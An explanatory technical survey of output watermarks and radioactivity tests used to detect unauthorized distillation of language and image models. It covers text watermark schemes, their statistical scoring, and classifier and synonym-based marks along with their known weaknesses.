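# Output watermarks and radioactivity for detecting unauthorized distillation

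## How distillation through an API works and how a text watermark marks the answers

Output watermarks are hidden statistical patterns in the text or images that an AI model produces. Anyone with the secret key can test for the pattern, but the output looks ordinary to everyone else. Most text watermarks began as a way to tell machine-written text from human writing, but they can also help detect distillation. If a rival company trains its own model on marked answers, the new model can carry a faint trace of the mark. Researchers call marked data with this property radioactive.

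A test for radioactivity is meant to detect unauthorized distillation. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires the teacher's abilities. It is unauthorized when the teacher's provider forbids it in its terms.

### Tokens, sampling and entropy

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The set of all its tokens is its vocabulary. In his 2022 talk *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson, who was then working at OpenAI, put the vocabulary of the company's GPT models at about 100,000 tokens. For each position in a text, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these logits into probabilities by giving token k the probability exp(l_k) divided by the sum of exp(l_i) over the whole vocabulary,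 where l_k is the logit of token k. In the sampling step, the provider's server draws one token at random according to these probabilities. It then appends the token to the text and runs the model again. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At zero the server always takes the most probable token, and at higher settings the same prompt can give a different answer each time.

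Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. For probabilities p it equals −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one token has probability 1 and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", where "overcast" and "grey" fit about equally well. In the title of Newton's book, only "Mathematica" can correctly follow "Principia". Every watermark in this section acts on the sampling step, so it can leave a trace only where the model has more than one plausible next token. Computer code and exact facts offer few such choices. Larger models also tend to be more certain of their next token, which gives a watermark fewer choices to influence.

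### Collecting a teacher's answers

A teacher model can be distilled without access to its inner workings. A customer sends a large number of prompts through the provider's API, the interface that lets one program query another, and stores the answers. The student model is then trained on these pairs of prompt and answer. For each token of an answer, the student computes probabilities for the possible tokens, and the training algorithm adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's token slightly more likely. Over enough pairs, the student comes to behave more like the teacher, even on prompts outside the collection. The collection can be modest. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with a training set of 100,000 pairs of instruction and answer, about 14 million tokens.

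AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about outsiders distilling them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes three campaigns against its Claude models to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. They ran over 16 million exchanges, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory accusing six AI companies based in China of distillation involving billions of extracted tokens.

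The provider sees only a stream of requests. One prompt of the kind Anthropic describes asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and back every insight with complete reasoning, and an honest customer might well send it. The prompt is recognizable as distillation only when variants arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Distillers try to hide this pattern. One reseller network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, some intermediaries automatically obscure the data that would identify the user.

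The distiller trains the model on its own computers, where the provider cannot observe the process. Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, request metadata and the timing of product releases. Such evidence helps indicate who collected the answers, but it does not show that a particular finished model was trained on them. A provider that watermarks its outputs hopes to show this by testing the finished model for evidence that it learned from marked text.

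### Three ways to mark text

The three best-known text watermarks all replace the random draw in the sampling step with one that the provider can partly reconstruct later. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) divides such schemes into a seed generator, a sampling algorithm and a scoring function. The seed generator hashes the last few tokens, called the watermark window, together with a secret key. The resulting seed looks random to anyone without the key, but the same tokens and key always produce the same seed. The seed determines which tokens the sampling algorithm favours at that position. A detector with the key can recompute the seed at each position in any text and measure how closely the text matches the favoured choices, without needing the model or the prompt.

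Anthropic compares the method to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves are effectively random for the players, but someone who knows pi and has a record of the game can work out where the moves came from.

**The green list.** Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the scheme that later work most often takes as its example. For every new token the server does the following:

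1. It runs the model on the text so far and obtains a logit for each token in the vocabulary.
2. It hashes the watermark window with the key and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
3. With that generator it splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ (gamma) of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
4. It adds a constant δ (delta) to the logit of every green token.
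5. It applies the softmax and draws the next token from the altered probabilities.

In the original scheme, the window is the single preceding token. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the general form, in which the window can be any width.

Adding δ to a logit multiplies the token's weight by exp(δ) before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, each green token's weight is multiplied by about 7.4. If all tokens are equally likely, the chance of drawing a green one rises from 25% to 71%, but a red token with a probability of 99% keeps at least 93%. The bias therefore mostly affects the output where several tokens are plausible. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also analysed a stricter version that bans red tokens. It is easier to detect, but it fails on predictable text. If "Obama" is on the red list after "Barack", for example,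 the model cannot write the name.

**Gumbel-max.** Aaronson's scheme does not change the model's probabilities before drawing a token. In his lecture, he explained the simplest case, where several tokens are equally probable and the server picks the one with the highest secret score. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. The seed assigns each token v a number R_v between 0 and 1, and the server selects the token with the largest R_v^(1/p_v), where p_v is the model's probability for v. Suppose "overcast" has probability 0.6 and R = 0.5, while "grey" has probability 0.4 and R = 0.7. The values are 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.31 and 0.7^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so the server selects "grey" despite its lower probability.

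The exponent 1/p_v makes each token v win with probability p_v, the probability the model assigns to it. If R_v is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that R_v^(1/p_v) stays below x is x^(p_v), so its density at x is p_v · x^(p_v − 1). For v to win with the value x, the values of all the other tokens must stay below x. Multiplying the density by the chances for the other tokens and integrating over x from 0 to 1 gives ∫ p_v · x^(Σp − 1) dx, which equals p_v because the probabilities sum to 1.

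The detector looks up the R value of every token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − R). In unmarked text each term averages 1, so the total for T tokens is about T, and it follows a gamma distribution. In marked text the winning tokens tend to have high R values. A winning token to which the model gave probability 1/2 contributes 1.5 on average, and one with probability 1/10 contributes about 2.9. A token with probability 1 wins whatever its R value is, so it contributes 1 on average, the same as in unmarked text.

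Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, the scheme of Dathathri and colleagues, uses a window of four tokens and picks each new token by **tournament sampling**. The seed feeds m functions, g₁ to g_m, each of which gives every token a 0 or a 1. The server draws 2^m candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities, repeats allowed, and pairs them at random. In each pair, the token with the higher g₁ value advances, with ties broken at random. The server then pairs the winners and compares them under g₂, and repeats this with the remaining functions until one token is left, which becomes the next token in the text. With m = 3, there are eight candidates and three rounds.

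The experiments mostly used 30 rounds, which would require more than a billion candidates per token. An implementation can avoid drawing them by calculating how each round changes the probabilities. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula in which one round changes a token's probability from p to p(1 + g − s), where g is the token's own value, 1 or 0, and s is the total probability of all tokens with a 1. If two words are equally likely and only one has a 1, their probabilities become 75% and 25%. Drawing pairs gives the same result, because the word with a 0 advances only when both candidates are that word, which happens one time in four.

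The detector averages the g values over all tokens and rounds. Unmarked text scores near 0.5, and marked text scores higher. Each extra round adds less evidence than the one before, because each round uses up some of the entropy that later rounds need.

### What distortion-free means

Gumbel-max and two-candidate tournament sampling both count as distortion-free. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (Zamir, 2026) defines a watermark as distortion-free if it leaves the generator's output distribution unchanged when averaged over the secret key. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) states the condition for a single token. For every probability distribution μ and every token y, the rule must return y with probability μ(y), where the probability is taken over the key's random numbers.

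A two-word example shows what the averaging hides. The model gives the likely word a probability of 90% and the unlikely word 10%. Exactly one of the two words is on the green list, and δ = 2. The table gives the probability that the likely word appears.

| Watermark | Key favours the likely word | Key favours the unlikely word | Average over all keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 98.5% | 54.9% | 76.7% |
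| Tournament, one round | 99% | 81% | 90% |
| Gumbel-max | 100% (nine keys in ten) | 0% (one key in ten) | 90% |

In the tournament row, keys that give both words the same value leave the probability at 90%. Even averaged over keys, the green list misses the original 90%, because its bias helps an unlikely word more than it helps a likely one, while the other two schemes match it exactly. Under any one key, however, Gumbel-max departs furthest from the model because it removes all randomness, so the same prompt and key always yield the same answer. Gloaguen and colleagues proved more generally that if the average over keys is the only constraint on a scheme, the version with the strongest signal must be deterministic.

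If a provider keeps one key, a repeated window gets the same push every time, so the pushes don't average out. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore refused to call Aaronson's scheme distortion-free. They argued that with one key and a short window, it favours certain word sequences over others, and they found the bias clearly noticeable on prompts such as a request for a list of 20 movies. Dathathri and colleagues attributed the disagreement to differing definitions of "distortion-free", which they ranked by strength. The weakest covers one token at a time, and Gumbel-max meets it. Stronger ones cover a whole response or a series of responses. To meet these, the server records which windows it has used and samples normally when one repeats. In most of their experiments, this record lasted for only one response, so a window that recurred in a later response got the same push again.

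Across millions of answers generated under one key, the same windows of text recur with the same favoured continuations. A student model trained on those answers can learn this pattern, even when each answer is faultless on its own.

### Scoring a text

Suppose someone finds a text of 100 tokens and checks it against a green list with γ = 0.25. A writer who knows nothing of the key lands on green about a quarter of the time, so the expected count is 25. The standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation around that figure, is √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 4.33. The detector counts 45 green tokens. The distance from expectation in standard deviations is the z-score:

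z = (45 − 25) / 4.33 ≈ 4.6

The p-value converts this distance into the probability that a text written without knowledge of the key would score at least this high. For z = 4.6, the normal distribution gives about 2 in a million. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) points out that this is only an approximation, because the z-test assumes a large sample. The exact calculation uses the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in independent trials, and gives about 11 in a million for 45 or more green tokens out of 100. This is almost six times as high as the approximation, but the evidence is still strong.

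The gap can be much wider in short texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a 36-token passage with 28 green tokens, where 9 would be expected, and report a p-value of 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The binomial p-value for those counts is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, several hundred times larger.

Both calculations treat the tokens as independent trials, but repetition breaks that assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the full name thirty times contains thirty green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended scoring each combination of window and token only once, which later papers call de-duplication.

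To turn a p-value into a decision, the tester fixes a threshold in advance. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that score above it. Under the bell curve, a threshold of z = 4 gives a rate of 3 in 100,000, so a platform that scanned a million human texts would wrongly flag about 30. A p-value is not the probability that a particular text is unmarked, because that also depends on how many of the scanned texts were marked.

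Power is the probability that the test flags a watermarked text. It depends on the text's length and entropy, and a higher threshold reduces power. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 passages of 200 tokens each with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. A passage needed about 128 green tokens to pass z = 4. The passages averaged 159.5, and the test detected 98.4% of them. It missed mainly low-entropy texts, often human-written passages that the model had memorized. When the researchers excluded the quarter of passages with the lowest entropy, the test detected all the rest.

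Those passages imitated news articles, a genre in which watermarks are relatively easy to detect. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested their own scheme on answers to typical user instructions, which are closer to what a distiller collects. The answers had a median length of around 100 tokens, and only about 25% of them reached a p-value of 0.01 or lower. A provider testing for distillation can still use weakly marked answers by pooling evidence across many of them, but it needs more text.

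### From a marked text to a marked model

Watermark detection examines a text. Its null hypothesis, the innocent explanation being tested, is that the writer did not use the key. A radioactivity test examines a model, and its null hypothesis is that nobody trained the model on the marked outputs. The p-value is then the probability of a score at least as high as the one observed if that hypothesis is true. A false positive in this test means accusing a company that did nothing wrong.

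The signal is also far fainter. The student's owner has no key and runs no watermarking rule when the student writes, so any trace consists of word preferences that the student absorbed in training. For the green list, Sander and colleagues note in their radioactivity paper that these preferences can show only after windows that occurred in the marked training text, because the hash makes the green lists of different windows unrelated. Running the ordinary detector on whatever the student writes therefore mostly measures noise. The tester has to steer the student towards those windows and score up to millions of tokens, whereas ordinary text detection needs only hundreds.

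How well the test can work depends on the tester's access to the suspected model. In Sander and colleagues' example, Alice sells access to a watermarked model, and Bob may have trained his own model on its outputs. If Bob publishes his model's parameters, Alice has open-model access, so she can feed any text into the model and read its predictions for the next token. With closed-model access, she sees only the text that the model returns, as with most commercial chatbots.

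The other distinction is whether Alice has a record of the outputs Bob trained on. In a supervised test, she has a record of everything her model generated for Bob, including the outputs he used for training. He may have used only a small part of it, so the paper defines a degree of supervision d, the share of the recorded outputs that went into training. If Alice logged a million answers and Bob trained on 100,000 of them, d is 0.1. In an unsupervised test, she has no such record because Bob used accounts she cannot link to him, and d is close to zero. She can still use her model to generate new watermarked text of the kind Bob probably collected and probe his model with it.

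Combining the two distinctions gives four settings. The most favourable to Alice is an open model for which she has a good record, and the least favourable is a closed model for which she lacks one. Sander and colleagues regard the unsupervised case as the most realistic, and the reseller networks in the 2026 reports fit it. Membership inference, the main alternative to a watermark, fails in this case because it tests whether a specific text was in a model's training data, and the provider does not know which texts to check.

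## 2019 to 2022: Marking the answers of image classifiers

Research on marks that a student inherits began with image classifiers. A classifier takes an image and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list, such as the ten digits or 43 kinds of traffic sign. Papers on classifiers usually call unauthorized distillation "model extraction" or "model stealing".

### Copying a classifier through its answers

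Model extraction works like distilling a language model, except that the distiller sends images and uses the teacher's answers as labels. The distiller needs neither the teacher's training data nor its architecture. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) copied six classifiers with 50,000 queries each. Their most effective attack used images collected independently of the teacher's training data. The student reached 99.1% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 99.4% for the teacher. It reached 74.6% against 80.0% on photographs of 256 kinds of object, and 65.1% against 80.4% on bird species. The same researchers had earlier replicated commercial image services for as little as $30.

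A provider can return only the most likely class, without the probabilities. In many of the tests this lowered the student's accuracy by less than one percentage point, although on bird species the loss reached 23.4 points.

Model owners could already mark a classifier by training it to give a surprising answer on a few secret images, for example to read a "1" with a small white square in the corner as a "9". Anyone who copies the model's parameters also copies this behaviour. But a distiller copies only the model's answers to the images it sends, and it has no reason to send digits with white squares.

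Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, showed the loss in a network small enough to check by hand. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and the correct output is 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 1. As a mark, the network must also output 1 whenever x₂ = −1. It computes

σ(R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1)

where R turns negative numbers into zero, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, with anything above 0.5 counting as a 1. For ordinary inputs the formula reduces to σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which gives the correct answer. At x₂ = −1 it becomes σ(x₁), which counts as a 1 for any positive x₁. A student trained on ordinary inputs learned σ(0.96R(x₁) + 1.08R(x₂) − 1). This is almost as accurate, but at x₂ = −1 it never exceeds σ(−0.04), just under 0.5, so the mark has disappeared.

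The same happened in a real network that classified handwritten digits. The teacher gave the secret answer on 99.98% of the marked test images, and its student gave it on 0.3%.

### Wrong labels chosen with a key

One remedy is to mark the answers that the distiller collects. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) leaves the teacher unchanged and has the API return a wrong label for a small, secretly chosen fraction r of queries. For each image, the server computes a 256-bit hash with a secret key. It reads the first 128 bits as a number and gives a wrong answer if that number is below r × 2¹²⁸. The other 128 bits determine how it shuffles the highest class probabilities so that a different class ranks first. A student trained on the answers memorizes the wrong labels as isolated exceptions. The provider keeps a list of each client's wrongly labelled images and can later check whether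 a suspect model repeats the errors.

The fraction of queries answered wrongly, r, depends on how many wrong labels the provider needs for a safe accusation. Szyller and colleagues required the suspect model to repeat at least half of them. They considered a provider with a million clients that might test one suspect against every client's list of wrong labels, and wanted the total chance of a false match to stay below 2⁻⁶⁴. Each test then needs a false positive rate below 5.4 × 10⁻²⁶. With ten classes, 109 wrong labels are enough, because an innocent model that matches each with probability 1/10 would match about 11, and an accusation requires 55. If copying a digit classifier takes 25,600 queries, r is 109/25,600, or 0.43%. With 256 classes, chance matches are rarer, so 27 wrong labels in 100,000 queries are enough, and r is 0.027%.

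For simplicity, the researchers assumed that all classes were equally likely. This is cautious for clear images, which an innocent model rarely misclassifies, but less so for ambiguous ones. The shuffle picks among the classes the teacher rated most probable, and an innocent model may confuse the same classes.

A provider must also show that it chose the test images before examining the suspect model. Any two classifiers disagree on some images, so a dishonest accuser could search for errors that the suspect already makes. Under DAWN, the provider publishes a cryptographic hash of its model on a timestamped public record, and later adds a hash of each client's list. A trusted judge checks the model and the list against their hashes, sends the listed images to the suspect's API, counts the answers that match the list, and confirms that the teacher would label those images differently. The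 accused company can rebut the charge by producing a model whose published hash is older than the teacher's.

In trials with two extraction attacks, the student models repeated between 71% and 100% of the wrong labels, well above the required 50%. Each client has its own list, so a match also identifies the account that collected the data.

An honest client loses at most about 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, but gets no warning when an answer is deliberately wrong. With the digit classifier, this happens in roughly one answer in 235, and sending the same image again returns the same wrong label. Szyller and colleagues mention medical imaging as a field where distillers would lack the data to remove the mark, but a deliberate error there could do serious harm.

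Spreading the queries over many accounts leaves fewer wrong labels on each account's list. To identify every account, the provider must raise r in proportion to the number of accounts. For the 256-class model, Szyller and colleagues calculated that raising r enough to identify 35 colluding accounts would cause a loss of less than 1%. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 used about 24,000 accounts, which is far too many for this method unless the provider can link them by other means.

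### Tying the mark to the task

Jia and colleagues looked for a mark that a student would learn from correct answers to ordinary images. They first examined why ordinary marks are lost in distillation. In a small digit classifier, marked and unmarked images activated largely different neurons. The distiller's queries activate only the neurons for the real task, so the student learns the task without the mark.

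Their method, entangled watermark embedding, trains the teacher to use the same neurons for both. The provider adds a trigger, such as the white square, to images of one class and labels them as another, the target class. During training it measures how thoroughly the marked images mix with ordinary images of the target class inside the network. The measure is the soft nearest neighbour loss:

SNNL = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln [ Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) ]

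Here xᵢ is the network's internal representation of image i at a given layer. The numerator sums over all other images j in the same group as i (marked or ordinary), and the denominator over all other images k. The temperature T sets how quickly an image's influence fades with distance. The fraction is the share of an image's neighbourhood that belongs to its own group. If the two groups form separate clusters, the share is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. If two equally large groups mix completely, the share is about one half and the loss is about ln 2 (0.69).

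The teacher's training minimizes the usual classification error minus κ (kappa) times the sum of this loss over the layers. Mixing the groups raises the loss and so lowers the total. A larger κ makes the mark more durable but lowers accuracy.

To test the method, Jia and colleagues let the distiller label the teacher's training images and train a student of the same architecture. In the table, "mark in student" is the share of marked images that the student assigned to the target class, minus the share that unmarked models assigned to it.

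| Task | Teacher accuracy, ordinary mark | Teacher accuracy, entangled mark | Mark in student, ordinary | Mark in student, entangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.0% | 98.9% | 0.3% | 65.7% |
| Clothing | 90.5% | 90.3% | 9.0% | 58.1% |
| Spoken words | 98.1% | 97.5% | 3.6% | 41.7% |
| Clothing, deeper network | 91.6% | 88.3% | 5.7% | 24.6% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 85.8% | 85.4% | 7.8% | 18.7% |
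| Photographs, 100 classes | 54.1% | 53.9% | 8.3% | 21.6% |

The entangled mark lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average and by 3.3 in the worst case. The teacher also had to train on 1.5 to 2 times as much data. Honest clients receive no deliberately wrong labels because the trigger appears only in the provider's own test images.

Even at the lowest rate in the table, the provider could claim ownership with 95% confidence after just under 100 queries. That confidence level is weak grounds for an accusation, because the test would wrongly flag about one in 20 unrelated models. More queries would strengthen the evidence only if the student carries the mark, and on the ten-class photographs the results had a spread of 12 points around the average of 18.7%. The mark also weakened in deeper networks and on harder tasks, and Jia and colleagues left open how to scale the method up.

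### Radioactive images

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) introduced the term radioactive data in *Radioactive data*, which studied the related problem of how to tell whether someone has trained a model on a particular collection of images. They altered the images and kept the labels correct. The term refers to the radioactive tracers that doctors use to follow a substance through the body.

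Most image classifiers work in two stages. The first turns an image x into a list of d numbers, its features φ(x). The second has a weight vector w for each class and chooses the class with the largest product w·φ(x). The marker draws a random direction u for each class and slightly changes the pixels of that class's images so that their features shift towards u. It finds these changes using a network it has already trained, and it penalizes visible differences. During training, each class's weight vector builds up from the features of that class's images, so it also shifts towards u.

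The test measures the cosine of the angle between u and w, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the suspect model never saw the marked images, its weights cannot depend on u, and the cosine has mean 0 and variance 1/d. With d = 512 features, the standard deviation is about 0.044, so a cosine of 0.2 would be strong evidence. The exact distribution is known, which gives a p-value for each class without any assumption about how models trained without the marked images behave.

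Fisher's method combines the p-values from all the classes by adding up −2 ln p. Suppose each of 1,000 classes gives an unremarkable p-value of 0.3. The sum is 2,408, whereas an innocent model would average 2,000 with a standard deviation of 63. The combined evidence is very strong, even though no single class gives meaningful evidence.

A suspect model trained from scratch has its own feature space, in which u has no meaning. The tester therefore runs unmarked images through both the marking network and the suspect, and fits a linear map between their features. The map translates the suspect's weights into the space where the tester drew u.

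Sablayrolles and colleagues marked 1% of ImageNet's 1.28 million images and obtained a p-value of about 10⁻⁴ for a network trained from scratch, with no noticeable change in accuracy. This result depended on training with random crops of each image, a standard technique. With central crops only, marking 1% of the images gave a p-value of about 0.2, and getting below 10⁻⁴ required marking 5%. The test also detected the mark in networks with other architectures.

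These tests require the suspect model's parameters. A tester who sees only the model's outputs can check whether it makes smaller errors on marked images than on unmarked ones, but this worked only when at least 20% of the training images were marked.

The researchers also tested distillation by training one network on partly marked images and then training a second on the first network's output probabilities. When 2% of the first network's training images were marked, testing the second network for the mark still gave a p-value below 10⁻³, and with 5% marked it was about 10⁻¹⁴.

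Sablayrolles and colleagues presented this as a proof of concept against trainers who do not look for the mark. Someone who analysed the feature space would probably find the marked direction.

A company that sells access to a classifier cannot use the method directly, because the distiller supplies the images and the company only labels them. When a model generates text or images, however, its answers are the training data, and the provider can mark them before sending them. The researchers worked at Meta's AI laboratory and the French institute Inria. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, which applied the idea to text in 2024, became a chapter of a thesis at the same two institutions.

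### Changing the probabilities

An API that returns probabilities for every class gives the provider more values to alter. Orekondy and colleagues altered them to disrupt a student's training. In each training step, the student's parameters move in the direction that best reduces its error on the teacher's answer. The server changes the probabilities so that this step points as far as possible from the direction the original probabilities would have produced.

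Since the provider cannot see the student, the server calculates the steps on a stand-in network with random parameters. It tries answers that each give one class probability 1, and picks the answer y* whose step deviates most. It then returns the mixture (1 − α)y + αy*, where y is the unaltered answer and α is as large as the provider's limit on distortion allows. The defence reduced students' performance by 30–53% on digits and 13–28% on bird species, and reduced the teacher's accuracy by 1–2%. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022), a successor, reports larger disturbances to the student's training steps. Researchers have since tried to spoil the reasoning traces of language models in a similar way.

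Orekondy and colleagues also describe a variant that always keeps the most likely class ranked first, so honest users who need only the label are unaffected. But a distiller who trains only on the labels gets the same data as from an undefended teacher. The researchers found that training on labels alone often works almost as well as training on probabilities.

*Cosine Model Watermarking Against Ensemble Distillation* (Charette, Chu and colleagues, 2022) hides a cosine wave in the teacher's output probabilities. Unlike prediction poisoning, this leaves a signature to test for. The wave is meant to survive when the distiller queries several teachers and trains on the average of their answers. Such averaging defeats DAWN, because the other teachers' correct answers outweigh one teacher's wrong label.

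The secret key consists of a target class, a frequency f and a random direction v. The server multiplies the pixel values of image x by v to get a single number p(x), and changes the target class's probability q to

(q + ε(1 + cos(f·p(x)))) / (1 + 2ε)

It adjusts the other classes so that the total stays at 1. With ε = 0.05, a probability of 0.9 becomes a value between 0.82 and 0.91, depending on the image. The provider also trains the teacher with the altered probabilities, which helps preserve accuracy.

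Averaging over N teachers shrinks the wave to 1/N of its height but leaves the frequency unchanged. The tester sends the suspect a sample of the distiller's stored queries, sorts the target class's probabilities by p(x), and compares the signal's strength at f with its strength at other frequencies. About 100 answers were enough with one teacher, and 1,000 with eight. Charette and colleagues also proved that the signal has a lower bound, which rises as the student's outputs approach the teachers' average, so a student that closely matches the probabilities must also reproduce the wave.

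They then ranked 110 students by signal strength, ten of which came from the marked teacher, while keeping the teacher's accuracy loss within 1%. With one or two teachers, the cosine mark and DAWN separated the students about equally well. With four or eight, the cosine mark did clearly better, although it needed a larger ε. A good ranking shows that marked students tend to score higher, but it doesn't give a p-value for a single suspect. The method also needs an API that returns probabilities.

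### How well the marks survived

Szyller and colleagues, who designed DAWN, found an effective way to remove its watermark. The first student gives no deliberately wrong answers, so the distiller can use it to label a fresh set of images and train a second student on those. With 100,000 new photographs, the second student for the 256-class task repeated only 10% of the wrong labels, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 71%. When distillers had few real images and relied on synthetic ones, their digit classifier's accuracy fell from 71% to 49%. The researchers concluded that DAWN cannot protect against a distiller with unlimited natural images.

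Entangled marks resisted pruning, which deletes rarely used neurons. Pruning enough to bring the mark below 20% lowered the student's accuracy by more than 40 points. An attacker who knew the method could do better by training the student to separate marked from ordinary images again. On the clothing task, this cut the mark from 49% to 23% when the attacker guessed the wrong pair of classes, and to 6% with the right pair. The student's owner could also filter out suspicious queries. Two standard anomaly detectors caught more than 90% of the marked images, but using them lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points.

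*SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), an independent comparison, tested eleven schemes for marking classifiers, including DAWN and entangled watermarks, against a wide range of attacks on two image datasets. It counted a scheme as robust if its owner could choose settings under which no attack produced an accurate model without the mark, and none of the eleven met this standard. No single attack removed every mark, but combinations of attacks did, while keeping the models accurate. Many of the attacks require access to a model's parameters. An API customer lacks the teacher's parameters but can apply these attacks to the student.

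The comparison did not cover radioactive data, and it predates the cosine watermark. In January 2025, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* attributed the revival of watermarking research mainly to generative models and the need to protect expensive commercial models. Its two chapters on monitoring AI models deal with language models. One tests for training on watermarked text, and the other places marks in the parameters of the large transformers that language models use.

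## 2021 to 2023: Synonym and probability marks for text generation services

A clear photograph usually has one correct label, so DAWN could mark a classifier's answers only by making some of them wrong. A service that translates or summarizes text can choose among several correct answers. For example, "this particular area" and "this particular region" can both be good translations of the same German phrase, and the provider can use a secret key to choose between them. A student model trained on enough of these answers learns the same word preferences.

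Such a mark also needs less record-keeping than DAWN, which keeps lists of wrong labels. A preference for certain words shows up in much of the student's output, so the tester can use any suitable inputs.

### Synonyms chosen by a secret rule

He, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark*, introduced the lexical watermark to expose copied text generation services. Venugopal and colleagues had marked machine translations as early as 2011, but their aim was to filter data. He's group prepares the rule in three steps:

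1. Rank the adjectives in the provider's training data by frequency. Nouns and verbs change form more often, which makes them harder to swap.
2. For each frequent adjective, take M little-used synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.
3. Hash each group of M + 1 words with a secret function, which picks one of them.

From then on, the service replaces the original adjective with the chosen word wherever it appears in the model's answer. In one example, "great" becomes "outstanding". A variant of the method chooses between the American and British spelling of each word.

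To test a suspect model, the provider sends it ordinary inputs and finds every word in the answers that belongs to one of the groups. The hit ratio is the share of these words that match the secret choice. The test assumes that an innocent model uses the M + 1 words of a group equally often, so the number of hits follows a binomial distribution with success probability 1/(M + 1). Suppose M = 1 and the answers contain 30 such words, of which 26 match. An innocent model would match 15 on average. The two-sided p-value is about 6 in 100,000.

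The researchers trained students on marked news summaries, image captions and translations from German. With M = 2, the students matched the secret choice in 91% to 100% of cases. The p-values were below 10⁻¹² for summaries, 10⁻¹⁴ for captions and 10⁻⁸ for translation. BLEU, which measures the overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 30.3 to 30.1, and the losses on the other two tasks were similarly small. Some individual sentences were still clumsy, and one student's output included the phrase "a outstanding deal of individual variability".

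The mark survived when the distiller sent legal texts, which differed from the provider's training data. It was also still detectable when only 10% of the student's training data came from the marked service. Xuanli He and colleagues thought the mark would also be useful in court, because a judge can follow a count of words more easily than a statistic about hidden bits.

### CATER ties the choice to grammar

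The rule is also easy to discover. *CATER* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared the 100 most frequent words in marked answers with those in ordinary web text. The replaced adjectives and their substitutes showed the largest changes in frequency. A distiller who finds these words can swap them back or choose among the synonyms at random. The spelling variant is even weaker, since converting all the text to one spelling system removes it.

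CATER keeps the overall frequency of each word steady by making the choice depend on the grammatical context. In the simplest version, the context is the part of speech of the preceding word. Suppose "area" and "region" together occur 1,000 times, and ordinary writers use "area" 60% of the time in every context. The provider could then set the following rule:

| Preceding word | Occurrences | Ordinary text, area / region | Marked text, area / region |
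|---|---|---|---|
| Article ("the") | 600 | 360 / 240 | 600 / 0 |
| Adjective ("rural") | 250 | 150 / 100 | 0 / 250 |
| Possessive ("our") | 150 | 90 / 60 | 0 / 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 / 400 | 600 / 400 |

The totals are identical, so counting words does not reveal the watermark. By contrast, the lexical watermark might have changed all 1,000 to "region". An ordinary writer follows CATER's rule in 360 + 100 + 60 = 520 cases, or 52%, while a student model that has learned the rule perfectly always follows it. If a suspect model uses words from the pair 100 times and follows the rule 80 times, that count is 5.6 standard deviations above the expected 52.

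To find good rules, the provider minimizes

D(P̂(w), P(w)) − (α/|C|) Σ D(P̂(w|c), P(w|c))

where P and P̂ are the word frequencies before and after marking, D is a squared distance, and the sum runs over the set C of contexts c. The first term penalizes changes in the overall frequencies, and the second rewards changes within each context. The experiments used the ten pairs whose overall frequencies changed least.

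A distiller who knows the method can look for contexts in which only one of the two words ever appears. Longer contexts make this search harder. With 36 parts of speech and three neighbouring words, there are 36³ = 46,656 possible contexts. If the distiller has collected 10,000 examples of a pair, at least 41,656 of these contexts occur at most once. A context that occurs once appears with only one of the two words, so it always looks as if a rule had fixed the choice, which makes the few real rules hard to identify.

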